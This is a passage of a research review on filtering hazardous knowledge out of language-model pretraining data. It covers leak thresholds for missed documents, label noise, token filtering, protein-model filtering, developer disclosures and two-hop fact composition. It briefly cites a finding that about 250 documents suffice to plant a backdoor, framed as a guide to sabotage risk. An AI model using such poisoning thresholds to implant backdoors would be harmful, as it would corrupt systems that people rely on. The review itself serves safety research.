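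Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the researchers extended the run to 512 billion tokens, so the model read each biography about 3,000 times. It still recalled almost nothing, although 1,000 exposures were plenty for the models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on biographies alone.

Gu and colleagues explain the difference by treating training as a way of allocating limited capacity. Using one more bit to store a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact appears in the corpus. Using that bit for patterns in web text also lowers the loss, but by less and less as the model grows, because a larger model has already captured the most useful patterns. Suppose the part of the web-text loss that a larger model could remove is A × M^(−α), where M is the model's capacity and A and α are constants. One extra bit then lowers that loss by αA × M^(−α−1). A rare fact is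 worth storing only if it saves more than this, so the minimum frequency is

f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

Tests on biographies that appeared at different frequencies gave an exponent of 1.15, fairly close to the 1.28 the theory predicted. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times as large can learn facts that are about 14 times as rare.

The 30% figure is specific to this experiment, in which 320,000 biographies shared the space. More generally, learning depends on how often each fact appears. In a similar experiment with 1.28 million biographies and a model of 410 million parameters, accuracy was near zero. Keeping only half of the biographies, so that each appeared more often, raised accuracy to 37%, but keeping 62.5% left it near zero. This is why blind spots in a filter are so dangerous. They leave some facts as common as they were before filtering, whereas a filter whose misses are scattered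 makes every fact rarer and may push them all below the threshold.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested dilution most directly, in *Hubble*. They inserted biographies, book passages and test questions into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with up to 256 copies of each, and trained models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. With the same number of copies, models trained on the larger corpus memorised less on nearly every task. The larger models needed fewer copies to memorise a text.

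The one-billion-parameter model also had not memorised the inserted text by the end of training if the text appeared only in the first quarter. Putting all the copies in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them over the whole run. A few pages that the filter misses in the annealing stage could therefore matter more than a larger number missed near the start.

In some of these experiments, models learned from only a few copies. After training on 16 copies of a biography in 100 billion tokens, the eight-billion-parameter model could supply personal details from it almost perfectly when the prompt included most of the other details. It did much worse when given only the person's name. On three of the tests, a single copy of a question raised accuracy on it.

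Other experiments produced far higher numbers because the model had a harder task. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, including paraphrases of four invented texts. Every 1,000 updates, they measured the probability the model gave to the answers to questions about those texts, then added more or fewer paraphrases. By the end they had used about 6.5 million tokens per text, or 0.003% of the training data, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The token count per text was about 15 times that of the 250 documents that planted a backdoor. The researchers caution that the number of paraphrases varied throughout training and that the paraphrases may have been less informative than natural text.

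Implanting a false fact by fine-tuning typically took 2,000 to 10,000 documents in *Believe It or Not* (2025), and less plausible facts needed more. Information about a real hazard in the documents a filter misses is usually easier for a model to learn, because it is true and fits with what the model has learned elsewhere.

### Which result should guide a leak estimate?

The backdoor and biography results conflict less than they appear to. Souly and colleagues mostly gave larger models proportionally more text. The exponent that Gu and colleagues measured implies that the number of documents needed to teach a fact falls by about 30% if the model and the corpus both grow tenfold. A nearly constant count is therefore roughly what one would expect for facts too.

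The results do conflict when only the corpus grows. Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the training text for their two smallest models, and 250 documents still created the backdoor. For a fact near the threshold, doubling the corpus should double the number of documents needed. Wei and colleagues found that a larger corpus did weaken memorisation. A leak estimate should therefore depend on how frequent the fact is in the corpus and how large the model is. The figure of 250 is more useful for judging the risk of deliberate sabotage.

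The biography experiments also allow a very rough extrapolation. In the models of 70 million and 410 million parameters, recall appeared when each biography came up about once every 100 to 400 million tokens. With an exponent of 1.15, a model of 7 billion parameters would need roughly 500 to 1,000 exposures over 10 trillion tokens. One with 70 billion would need about 30 to 70. The 20 missed pages about Skerrow would be well below the threshold for the smaller model but close to it for the larger one.

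These numbers are too uncertain to use as a safety margin. They extrapolate from small models to one up to a thousand times as large, and they assume evenly spaced exposures to short biographies. They also apply only to exact recall, and a model may recognise an answer, or relearn it quickly, after fewer exposures than exact recall requires. The extrapolation is more useful as a warning that a miss rate acceptable for one model may be too high for its larger successor.

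### How labelling errors weaken a filter

So far the estimates have concerned single facts. For a whole subject, Rathi and Radford measured what happens when the filter makes more mistakes. They filtered medical text token by token, as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge. Their best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. To simulate a worse one, they flipped some of its labels at random, which left some medical tokens in the training data and removed some harmless ones. If *a* is the classifier's original accuracy and *r* is the share of labels flipped, the new error rate is

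error = 1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a)

With an accuracy of 0.89, flipping 5% of the labels raises the error rate from 11% to about 15%.

For each error rate, the researchers trained a series of models with up to 521 million parameters. They measured the filter's effectiveness by how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. As the error rate rose, effectiveness fell sharply at first and then more slowly. A small improvement to a good classifier may therefore help more than a small improvement to a poor one. However, the errors in this experiment were random, so they left stray tokens throughout the medical text. A real classifier may instead miss whole topics, and the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of such errors.

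Developers can partly make up for a weak classifier by setting a stricter threshold, so that the filter removes even text that the classifier scores as only somewhat likely to be unwanted. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 medical pages and 100,000 harmless ones. At the normal threshold, the filter misses 50 medical pages and wrongly removes 1,000 harmless pages. At a stricter one, it misses 10 and wrongly removes 10,000. The stricter threshold therefore leaves 80% less medical text but only 9% less harmless text.

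Rathi and Radford found that this tradeoff improved as models grew, because larger models could learn the retained subjects from the remaining text. But stricter filtering made every model somewhat worse on non-medical text too. Glarou and Jaggi removed 20% of all tokens in their corpus to keep medicine out, four times the 5% that their classifier rated most medical.

Good labels may be scarce in a hazardous domain, because few people can recognise the dangerous details. Rathi and Radford tested this by training a strong classifier on labels produced by a weak one. The strong classifier became more accurate than the weak one when it labelled individual tokens, but less accurate when it labelled whole documents. They also warn that much larger models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that get past the filter, and call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

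Small error rates also did disproportionate harm in a fine-tuning study, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026). The researchers added a special prompt to training examples that showed an unwanted trait, to stop the trait from spreading to the model's ordinary behaviour. When they left the prompt off 5% of those examples, about 60 of 1,250, the trait leaked 7 percentage points more often, compared with 37 points when they left it off 50%. A tenth as many errors therefore caused about a fifth as much extra leakage.

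### A comparison with unsafe images

Image generators show a similar pattern. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same text-to-image model on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures, such as violent or sexual ones. They gave each model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them designed to draw out unsafe images. The share of unsafe outputs was 16.6% with no unsafe pictures in training, 20.6% when 1.2% of the training pictures were unsafe, 25.5% at 5%, and 26.4% at 9.6%. On ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe.

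The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The researchers placed the same 96,000 unsafe pictures in a dataset of about 8 million images and in one of 1 million, and trained a model on each for the same number of updates. With the larger dataset, 20.6% of outputs were unsafe, compared with 26.2% with the smaller. The model trained on the smaller dataset also saw each unsafe picture about eight times as often, so the researchers tested whether repetition explained the difference. When they doubled the length of training and kept the share of unsafe pictures at 0.6%, the rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%.

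This agrees with the evidence on dilution, but the comparison has two limits. An image generator can produce a violent scene by combining ordinary objects and actions it learned from safe pictures, which may be why so many outputs were unsafe even with no unsafe pictures in training. A language model usually can't work out an arbitrary name like Edith Vann by combining other things it learned. The study also measured how often a model produced a type of content, but a user may need only one correct answer about a hazardous fact.

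### Facts on pages that the filter should keep

Even a perfect document filter can leave exposures to the target domain, because pages on permitted subjects sometimes mention it. For example, OpenAI trained its 2019 language model GPT-2 on English documents, a few of which contained a phrase or sentence in French. A document classifier would have correctly labeled those pages as English. In one example from Rathi and Radford, a speaker says in English that he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". From such snippets, GPT-2 learned enough French that people could draw out basic abilities with a suitable prompt.

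The estimate therefore needs another term:

exposures = (missed documents + permitted documents that state the fact) × passes over the data

Suppose that, besides the 400 pages about the Skerrow lighthouse, 60 travel articles and obituaries mention that Vann designed it, and the filter misses all 60. Cutting the miss rate on the 400 pages from 5% to 1% reduces the missed pages from 20 to 4, but total exposures to the fact fall only from 80 to 64. A better document classifier is hardly worth the effort in this case.

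French was probably unusually easy to pick up this way. Every snippet of French helps a model learn the same common words and grammar, while a sentence about Vann doesn't teach it who built another lighthouse. The GPT-2 result is therefore stronger evidence about skills and general familiarity than about isolated facts. Token-level filtering can remove the sentence about Vann and keep the rest of the obituary, and some training methods can still work when some hazardous documents are unlabelled.

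### The experiment that nobody has run

Nobody has published a measurement of how many missed documents it takes to teach a language model a real hazardous fact. Glarou and Jaggi did not systematically vary the quality of their classifier, and the label-noise experiments measured loss on medical text as a whole. More broadly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers do not yet fully understand how the contents of training data relate to a model's capabilities.

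Researchers could approximate this experiment with harmless facts. They could choose several hundred obscure facts from a technical subject and remove every statement of them from a large corpus, including passing mentions. For each fact, they would then add back a randomly chosen number of documents, from zero to a few hundred. Different people would write these documents in the style of real papers and web pages. Some facts would appear evenly throughout training, and others only in the annealing stage. A separate group of facts should use documents that a real filter had missed, since these may differ from a random sample.

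The researchers would need to repeat this with several model sizes and at least two corpus sizes, to separate the effect of the number of documents from that of their frequency. They would test free recall, recognition and the speed of relearning. Facts with no documents put back would be the baseline.

The main obstacle is the computing power required. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed 15 days on eight high-end GPUs to train their model of 1.5 billion parameters, and they estimate that a comparable run with 7 billion parameters would take several weeks on 128 GPUs. But they fitted ten experiments into their single training run, changing 1.8% of the training data with little effect on the model's overall performance. A developer already training a large model could add the harmless facts to that run with little extra computing power.

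## Does filtering a subject out of the training data work?

Models trained on filtered text know much less about the removed subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and nearly as much about most other subjects. The size of the drop depends on how broad the filter is, and broad filters also remove a lot of harmless text. Most of the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

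### A keyword list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues give the fullest public account of a hazard filter, which they built in two stages. They started with 24,453 documents that the creators of WMDP-Bio had collected as examples of the target domain. They used a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, to extract key terms from these documents, then ran a simple text search for the terms across the whole training corpus. Any document with fewer than two of the terms stayed in, which cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents without using a neural network to process them.

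A word like "pathogen" also appears in gardening advice, so the second stage used a small classifier, ModernBERT-Large, to check only the documents that the keyword search had flagged. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including target-domain papers, ordinary biology and general text. It estimated the probability that each flagged document belonged to the target domain. This took 0.83% as much computation as training the language model. The whole filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 high-end GPUs.

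The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, which came to 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of annealing documents. A weaker filter did the same for pretraining but used the classifier on the flagged annealing documents, and removed only 4.96% of all annealing documents. The classifier therefore labeled nearly half of the flagged annealing documents harmless. If the pretraining text was similar, the strong filter removed almost one harmless document for every harmful one. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this because they wanted to miss as little harmful text as possible. To replace the lost text, they trained the filtered models on a little of the remaining text again, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

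The filtered models did no better than random guessing on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options. They scored lower than the unfiltered model on the cleaned-up multiple-choice version, but higher than models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method. Some of their remaining multiple-choice score may reflect test-taking habits, which filtering out biology text would not remove. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge, everyday physical reasoning and predicting the last word of a passage.

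### What a 33% reduction means

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced a model's harmful knowledge by 33% relative to chance. Its accuracy on four-option questions from the WMDP benchmark fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, they counted only the margin above that:

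share of knowledge kept = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The model therefore lost a third of its margin over guessing, but that was only 2.9 percentage points. A fall from 85% to 65% would also count as a 33% reduction. Subtracting chance is reasonable because it gives a model no credit for lucky guesses, but when the unfiltered model scores so close to chance, small errors in the accuracies change the result a lot. Chen and colleagues give each accuracy an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Shifting the two accuracies by that much in opposite directions would make the reduction as low as 25% or as high as 41%.

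The true effect on knowledge may also have been larger than a third, because some of the 8.7 points may have come from test-taking habits such as picking the longest option.

A developer can't tell how well a filter works from its accuracy on a convenient test set, and may have to train a model on the filtered data to find out. In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier on documents written by a language model. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prompt describing what to flag, had an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run on the entire corpus. But when the researchers added the prompted classifier as a second step after the small one, the resulting model did slightly better on the weapons questions than a model trained without filtering. They suspect that the synthetic test documents were too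 unlike real web pages. The small classifier worked better alone, and produced the 33% result.

### Filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford filtered medical text token by token, using a sparse autoencoder to label the tokens. This tool separates a model's internal activations into thousands of features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. They selected 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 9B and labelled a token as medical if at least two of them were unusually active. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker medical signals, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

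Rathi and Radford used a nine-billion-parameter model to label only a sample of the corpus, because running it over all the text would have taken too much compute. They then trained a 224-million-parameter classifier to reproduce the labels. The classifier reads the text in both directions, because the words after "virus" may show whether a page is about disease or computers.

They tried two ways of dropping the flagged tokens. Suppose an obituary reads "Vann, who designed the lighthouse at Skerrow, loved sailing", and the classifier flags the clause about the lighthouse. With masking, the model still reads the whole sentence, but training ignores how well it predicted the flagged clause. No update makes those words more likely, though the model uses them as context for predicting "loved sailing" and may learn something about them that way. With removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged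 token, so the model never reads the clause, but the remaining text has gaps.

Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. At the 521-million-parameter size, they tried removing different shares of the tokens, from 3% to 50%. Whenever token filtering and document filtering worsened predictions of medical papers equally, token filtering worsened predictions of biology papers less.

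They expressed the damage as a compute slowdown, which is more meaningful than loss. Suppose a filtered model took 10,000 units of compute to train and has a loss of 3.0 on medical text. If an unfiltered model reaches the same loss after 100 units, the slowdown is 10,000 / 100 = 100, which means 99% of the filtered model's training was wasted as far as medicine is concerned. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 with token removal.

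These slowdowns can be converted into model sizes because Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of parameters. A 30-fold slowdown leaves a model of 1.8 billion parameters about as good at medical text as an unfiltered model with 330 million. A 7,000-fold slowdown makes it equivalent to one with about 21 million. That is smaller than any model in the main series, so the 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the unfiltered curve past its smallest model, and "thousands" would be safer. Putting the knowledge back takes far less computation than these slowdowns might suggest.

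Masking acts directly on the loss for medical tokens, so loss overstates its effect. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on questions. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance. The models also wrote free-form answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 graded. Token filtering reduced correct answers by a factor of 10 to 20, and one reply described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". Document filtering had a milder effect.

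### A cleaner test with proteins

Medicine has no sharp boundary, so every medical filter depends on someone's judgement of what counts as medical. It is much easier to remove a subject completely from the training data of a protein language model, because protein databases record which organism each sequence comes from. These models learn by predicting hidden amino acids, much as text models predict words, and biologists use them to estimate how a mutation will affect a protein. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) used these records to study filtering at several model sizes.

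The researchers defined six sets of proteins, each containing the next:

| Tier | What it contains |
|---|---|
| 0 | All viral proteins and other proteins that closely resemble them |
| 1 | All viral proteins |
| 2 | Proteins from viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants |
| 3 | Proteins from viruses that infect humans |
| 4 | Proteins from viral pathogens of concern |
| 5 | Proteins from influenza A |

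They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on the full data and on data without tier 0, 1, 2 or 3. At the largest size, they tried only the two broadest filters. Each model trained on about 315 billion tokens.

Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral sequences, while loss on non-viral sequences changed by no more than 0.008. The researchers also compared the models' predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. At 3 billion parameters, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation between the two by 0.124 for viral proteins and did not affect it for non-viral proteins. In models of 150 million parameters or fewer, filtering had no significant effect on these predictions, probably because even the unfiltered models were poor at them.

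The damage was very uneven. Retroviruses, the family that the unfiltered models predicted best, accounted for about 78% of the largest model's lost ability to predict viral sequences. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation on mutations fell by only 0.018. A filter can remove only what the model would otherwise have learned, so a developer who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the filter had weakened the model on every virus.

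Broader filters also brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, filtering out tier 0 removed 42 times as many database entries as filtering out tier 3, but raised loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times as much. The extra benefit of the broader filter was larger in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes may be due to chance.

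### Why the effect grows with model size

In both the medical and the protein experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened as the models grew, because the unfiltered models improved more. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered protein models' correlation on viral mutations rose by 0.196. For models that had never trained on viral proteins, it rose by only 0.071, presumably because they applied what they had learned from other proteins. On non-viral mutations, the two groups gained almost exactly the same amount.

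A simplified formula shows how this affects the compute slowdown. Let C be the computation used in training, and suppose that loss on the removed subject falls as A × C^(−a) without filtering and as B × C^(−b) with it, where *b* is smaller than *a*. The slowdown S is then the number for which an unfiltered model with computation C / S has the same loss as a filtered one with C:

S = (B / A)^(1/a) × C^(1 − b/a)

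If *b* is half of *a*, 100 times as much computation makes the slowdown ten times as large. Rathi and Radford did find that loss on medical text fell more slowly with scale in their filtered models.

The same formula shows that as the slowdown grows, a filtered model can fall further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still improve at the removed subject. If computation increases 100-fold and the slowdown tenfold, the filtered model's ability there matches that of an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much computation as the one it matched before. If the danger begins at some fixed level of ability, filtering may only delay the point at which models reach it.

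If larger models also learn more from the text that a filter misses, filtering could work better as models grow, up to some size, and then work worse, a pattern Rathi and Radford call "U-shaped" scaling. Neither their experiments nor the protein study found such a turning point. Maiwald and colleagues later trained the filtered models on the removed sequences, expecting larger models to need less data to catch up. The larger models improved more with each update, but they started so much further behind that they needed more data overall.

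This is good evidence that the wider gap can outweigh faster learning, but it doesn't settle the question of missed documents. The protein filters relied on database labels and probably missed very little, so a large model had almost nothing to learn from. The medical classifier missed some tokens, but the largest model in that experiment trained on only about 36 billion tokens, assuming the usual ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. In Gu and colleagues' experiments on invented biographies, models went from recalling almost nothing to recalling a good deal once they passed a certain size. A steady trend among small models wouldn't show that such a jump was coming. If a large model learned a few dangerous facts from missed pages, its average loss on the whole subject would barely change.

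### What the neighbouring subjects lose

The unwanted losses from filtering are mostly in harmless subjects close to the target domain. O'Brien and colleagues found only minor effects on the high-school and college biology sections of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. They excluded the exam's virology and medical genetics questions from this comparison because those overlap too much with WMDP-Bio. That makes sense for testing the retained domain, but virology is where one would expect the most damage. The result suggests that a filtered model could still help a biology student, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the model could help a virologist.

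Chen and colleagues also found that strict filtering did the most harm to ordinary chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, scores didn't drop significantly on any of their tests of harmless knowledge, but knowledge about weapons fell by only 2.9 points. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter reduced models to chance on the test without answer options, and it discarded more than 8% of the corpus. The two experiments used different tests and models, so they aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a developer who wants a large effect has to lose a good deal of legitimate science. Replacing the lost text can help. With their weaker filter, O'Brien and colleagues replaced the discarded text with flagged documents that the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same.

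After token filtering, Rathi and Radford's largest models did slightly worse on questions about biology, the subject closest to the one filtered out, but no worse on other sciences or the humanities.

Filtering can also make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable increase in other refusals. Rathi and Radford think it had learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why the filtered models could recognise medical text but struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease. A developer could probably train such a model to refuse a whole removed subject, but not to answer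 questions about one part of it and refuse another.

Keyword lists can also remove more text about some subjects than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) tested filters for offensive language on ordinary web pages. One widely used word list removed 4.2% of the sentences naming Western women but only 2.3% of those naming Western men. A list of biological terms might similarly remove far more text from some harmless fields than from others, and an average score across all of biology would not show the difference.

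### What developers disclose

Outsiders know very little about how companies filter the data for their commercial models. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that descriptions of filtering had become more generic over time, and that few developers now publish enough detail for anyone to repeat the process. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that several leading developers mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much, or how they had checked the result.

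The documents from 2026 are no more specific. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, describes more than 10 trillion tokens of text as "filtered for quality and safety". It lists keyword rules and classifiers among the possible methods for removing illegal content, but doesn't mention biology or weapons. For the earlier GPT-5.6, OpenAI described "rigorous filtering" to reduce potential risks and gave sexual content involving minors as an example of what its classifiers target.

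OpenAI was more specific about an open-weight model it released in 2025. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), the company said it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", with filters it had already used for GPT-4o. This statement doesn't include the amount removed or the effect on the model. Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep such details private because of competition and worries about copyright.

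Developers of biological models are more open about this. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, say they left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, and that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, say they excluded a large set of viral proteins. Outside researchers can therefore test what these exclusions achieve.

Anthropic's published descriptions of its data filtering have hardly changed despite its own experiment. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification", and Anthropic used nearly the same words for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic also judges in the 2026 card that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Either the filtering left the relevant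 knowledge in place, or the model could give this help without it.

Anthropic instead relies heavily on safeguards applied when the model is used. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two newer products are also the same underlying model. Fable, which is open to everyone, has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply to use Mythos. This lets Anthropic offer biomedical researchers a more capable assistant without training a second model, but any hazardous knowledge Mythos has is also in Fable's weights.

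## Can a model combine two facts it learned separately?

Suppose one page in a training corpus mentions that Edith Vann's closest friend was Ruth Calder, a page on another site gives Calder's year of birth as 1950, and no page connects the two facts. "In what year was Edith Vann's closest friend born?" is a two-hop question because answering it takes two facts in sequence. Calder is the bridge entity because she is the answer to the first step and the subject of the second, though the question never names her.

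A model can usually combine two facts it learned separately if it can write out its steps. Once it has written "Vann's closest friend was Ruth Calder", it only has to answer an ordinary question about Calder. Latent composition is harder because the model has to combine the facts inside the network and answer straight away. In experiments, models almost never do this with invented facts, but the newest models often do it with well-known real facts. The ability to combine facts matters for filtering because a filter can remove every page that states a hazardous conclusion and still leave the harmless pages from which it follows.

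### Two lookups in one pass

A language model is a stack of layers (Llama 3 8B has 32), and it computes each token in a single pass from the bottom layer to the top. On the usual account, a two-hop answer takes shape in this order:

1. Early layers process the words "Edith Vann's closest friend" and retrieve the name, so the activations at that position come to represent Calder.
2. Middle layers carry this representation to the end of the question, where the answer has to appear.
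3. Later layers use it to look up Calder's year of birth.
4. The last layers turn the result into a probability for each possible next token.

The third step can fail even if the model has learned the year. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes a case in which the first fact is stored around layer 20 and the second around layer 10. By the time the network has found the bridge, the pass has already gone through the layer that holds the second fact. A direct question about Calder still works because her name enters at the first layer. Written steps help so much because writing her name out feeds it back in at that layer.

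However, bad ordering can't be the whole problem. If each fact sat at a random depth, the two would be in the right order about half the time. If the model held *k* copies of the second fact at random depths, at least one would come after the first fact with probability k / (k + 1), or two-thirds for two copies. If ordering were the only problem, a model should therefore be right at least half the time, but the measured results are far worse.

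### The two-hop curse

An earlier version of the paper by Balesni and colleagues was called *The Two-Hop Curse*. They invented 693 chains of two facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. The training data gave each question and answer in 30 wordings. For 450 of the chains, it also included the two-hop question with its answer, so that the models could learn how such questions work, while the other 243 appeared only as separate facts.

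The models learned the single facts perfectly and did well on the unseen two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, their accuracy was no better than chance. The researchers could also measure loss in the two open models, and it was about the same for the right city as for a city taken at random from the other answers. This is a much stronger result than a low score because it shows that these models had not even begun to favour the right answer.

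To put the facts in the right order across the layers, Balesni and colleagues then trained only the lower layers on the first facts and only the middle layers on the second. They then trained the whole network on two-hop examples. Loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. In another attempt, they rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity at layer 10. It learned to do so for the people in the training examples, but not for anyone else.

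Having one real fact in the pair made a large difference. The researchers taught Llama 3 8B invented facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked it who created the person's favorite language or what year it was released. The model knew more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered about 20% of the combined questions without writing out intermediate steps. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have scored about 64%, so it succeeded in roughly a third of those cases.

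### Why the second fact is the obstacle

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) offers an explanation of why a real second fact helps. The researchers trained an eight-layer model from scratch on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities, written as symbols. They also trained it on 273,600 two-hop questions with answers, built from only 95% of the facts. The model learned the remaining 5% only as single facts.

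After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact came from the 95%, whichever group the first fact came from. If the model had only ever seen the second fact alone, accuracy stayed near chance no matter how long training continued.

Zhang and colleagues traced this to how the layers divide the work. By layer 5, the model had represented the bridge entity correctly in both kinds of question. When they replaced that representation with one of the same entity taken from a different fact, a fully trained model usually still gave the right answer, so the first step was sound. But when the model learns "Calder was born in 1950" as a single fact, its lower layers do the whole lookup, and the upper layers only convert 1950 into output. The upper layers are therefore not trained to find the year from a representation of Calder, which a two-hop question requires.

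Two changes to the training support this explanation. The first trained the upper layers on the neglected facts, presented as internal representations instead of words, and greatly improved accuracy. The second made the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so each question in effect passes through the same layers twice, and a lookup learned in the lower layers is available again on the second pass. In this looped model, accuracy on questions with a neglected second fact rose to 97% if the first fact was familiar and 84% if it was not. On natural-language facts, the figures were 79% and 66%.

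This fits the experiment with programming languages. Scala is a real language that people have written about in many ways, and some of that text probably gave the model practice at using facts about Scala as a second step. Nadia's preference was new, but the model only had to use it as the first step. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the model should fail when the first fact is real and the second is new, but Balesni and colleagues didn't test that pairing.

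### When the model has met the combination before

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that training on more statements that combine two facts helps only with the people those statements mention. They extended Allen-Zhu and Li's synthetic biographies by giving each of 100,000 invented people one friend and one enemy. Half of the people could appear in combined statements during pretraining. The other half had friends and enemies only among themselves, and the model read about them only in ordinary biographies.

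With biographies alone, the model answered 97% of single-fact questions correctly and 1% of two-hop questions. Among people in the first half, it named the right friend 86% of the time and the right birthday 92% of the time. If it had chained those two abilities, it would have scored about 79% on the birthdays of friends.

The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the first half of the population, using ordinary sentences, database-style records or both. Some named the bridge, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford", and some left it out, as in "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford". The best mixture raised two-hop accuracy to 76% for people in the first half whose two-hop questions had not been part of fine-tuning. For the second half of the population, accuracy was 1–2% with all nine. It was zero when the researchers counted only questions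 for which the model knew both facts.

The 76% is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" already answers the two-hop question, so the model may just be recalling a sentence it has read. The other results also weaken the case for composition. Additions that only named the bridge left accuracy at 2%, probably because the model could predict "Ashford" from "Delia Crane" without connecting the city with Marcus. Three-hop accuracy never rose above 2%. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

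The main models had only 124 million parameters, though the failure without added text persisted at 774 million. The experiment also had just two kinds of relationship, whereas a real corpus uses facts in far more varied ways. A sentence that skips the bridge still states the conclusion, so a filter has to catch it like any other statement of the hazardous fact.

### Facts that share a page

A model can combine two facts much more easily if they appear together in its training data. When Balesni and colleagues put both facts of a chain in the same training document, Llama 3 8B began to answer two-hop questions without written steps. They suggest that the model then learns a direct link. If "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" always appear in that order in one document, "Russ" alone helps to predict "Showing", and the model doesn't need "Hay" as a bridge.

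Developers also place facts near each other by accident when they pack several documents into each training sequence to avoid wasting space. In some set-ups, the model can use one document as context for predicting the next. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models further on Wikipedia articles, either one at a time or in packs of related ones. With six articles per pack, a three-billion-parameter Llama model answered 67.5% of the questions in one multi-hop test correctly, compared with 56.7% without packing. On another test, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 79.2%.

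Packing helped only if the model could attend across documents and the researchers reshuffled the packs on each pass through the data. Packs of ten did worse than packs of six, and the models misremembered the contents of articles more often. These models wrote out the articles they recalled before answering, so the gains don't show that packing helps a model combine facts without writing them out. Prato and colleagues also drew each pack from articles chosen for the same question. In ordinary pretraining, where neighbouring documents are mostly random, a page about Vann would rarely land next to one about Calder.

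### Shortcuts in tests on real facts

When a model answers a question about real facts, it is hard to tell whether it combined two facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which appears alongside Johansson's name on many pages about her life and films. A model could answer correctly from that association, or by guessing a country that often hosts the Games, without retrieving her birth year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.

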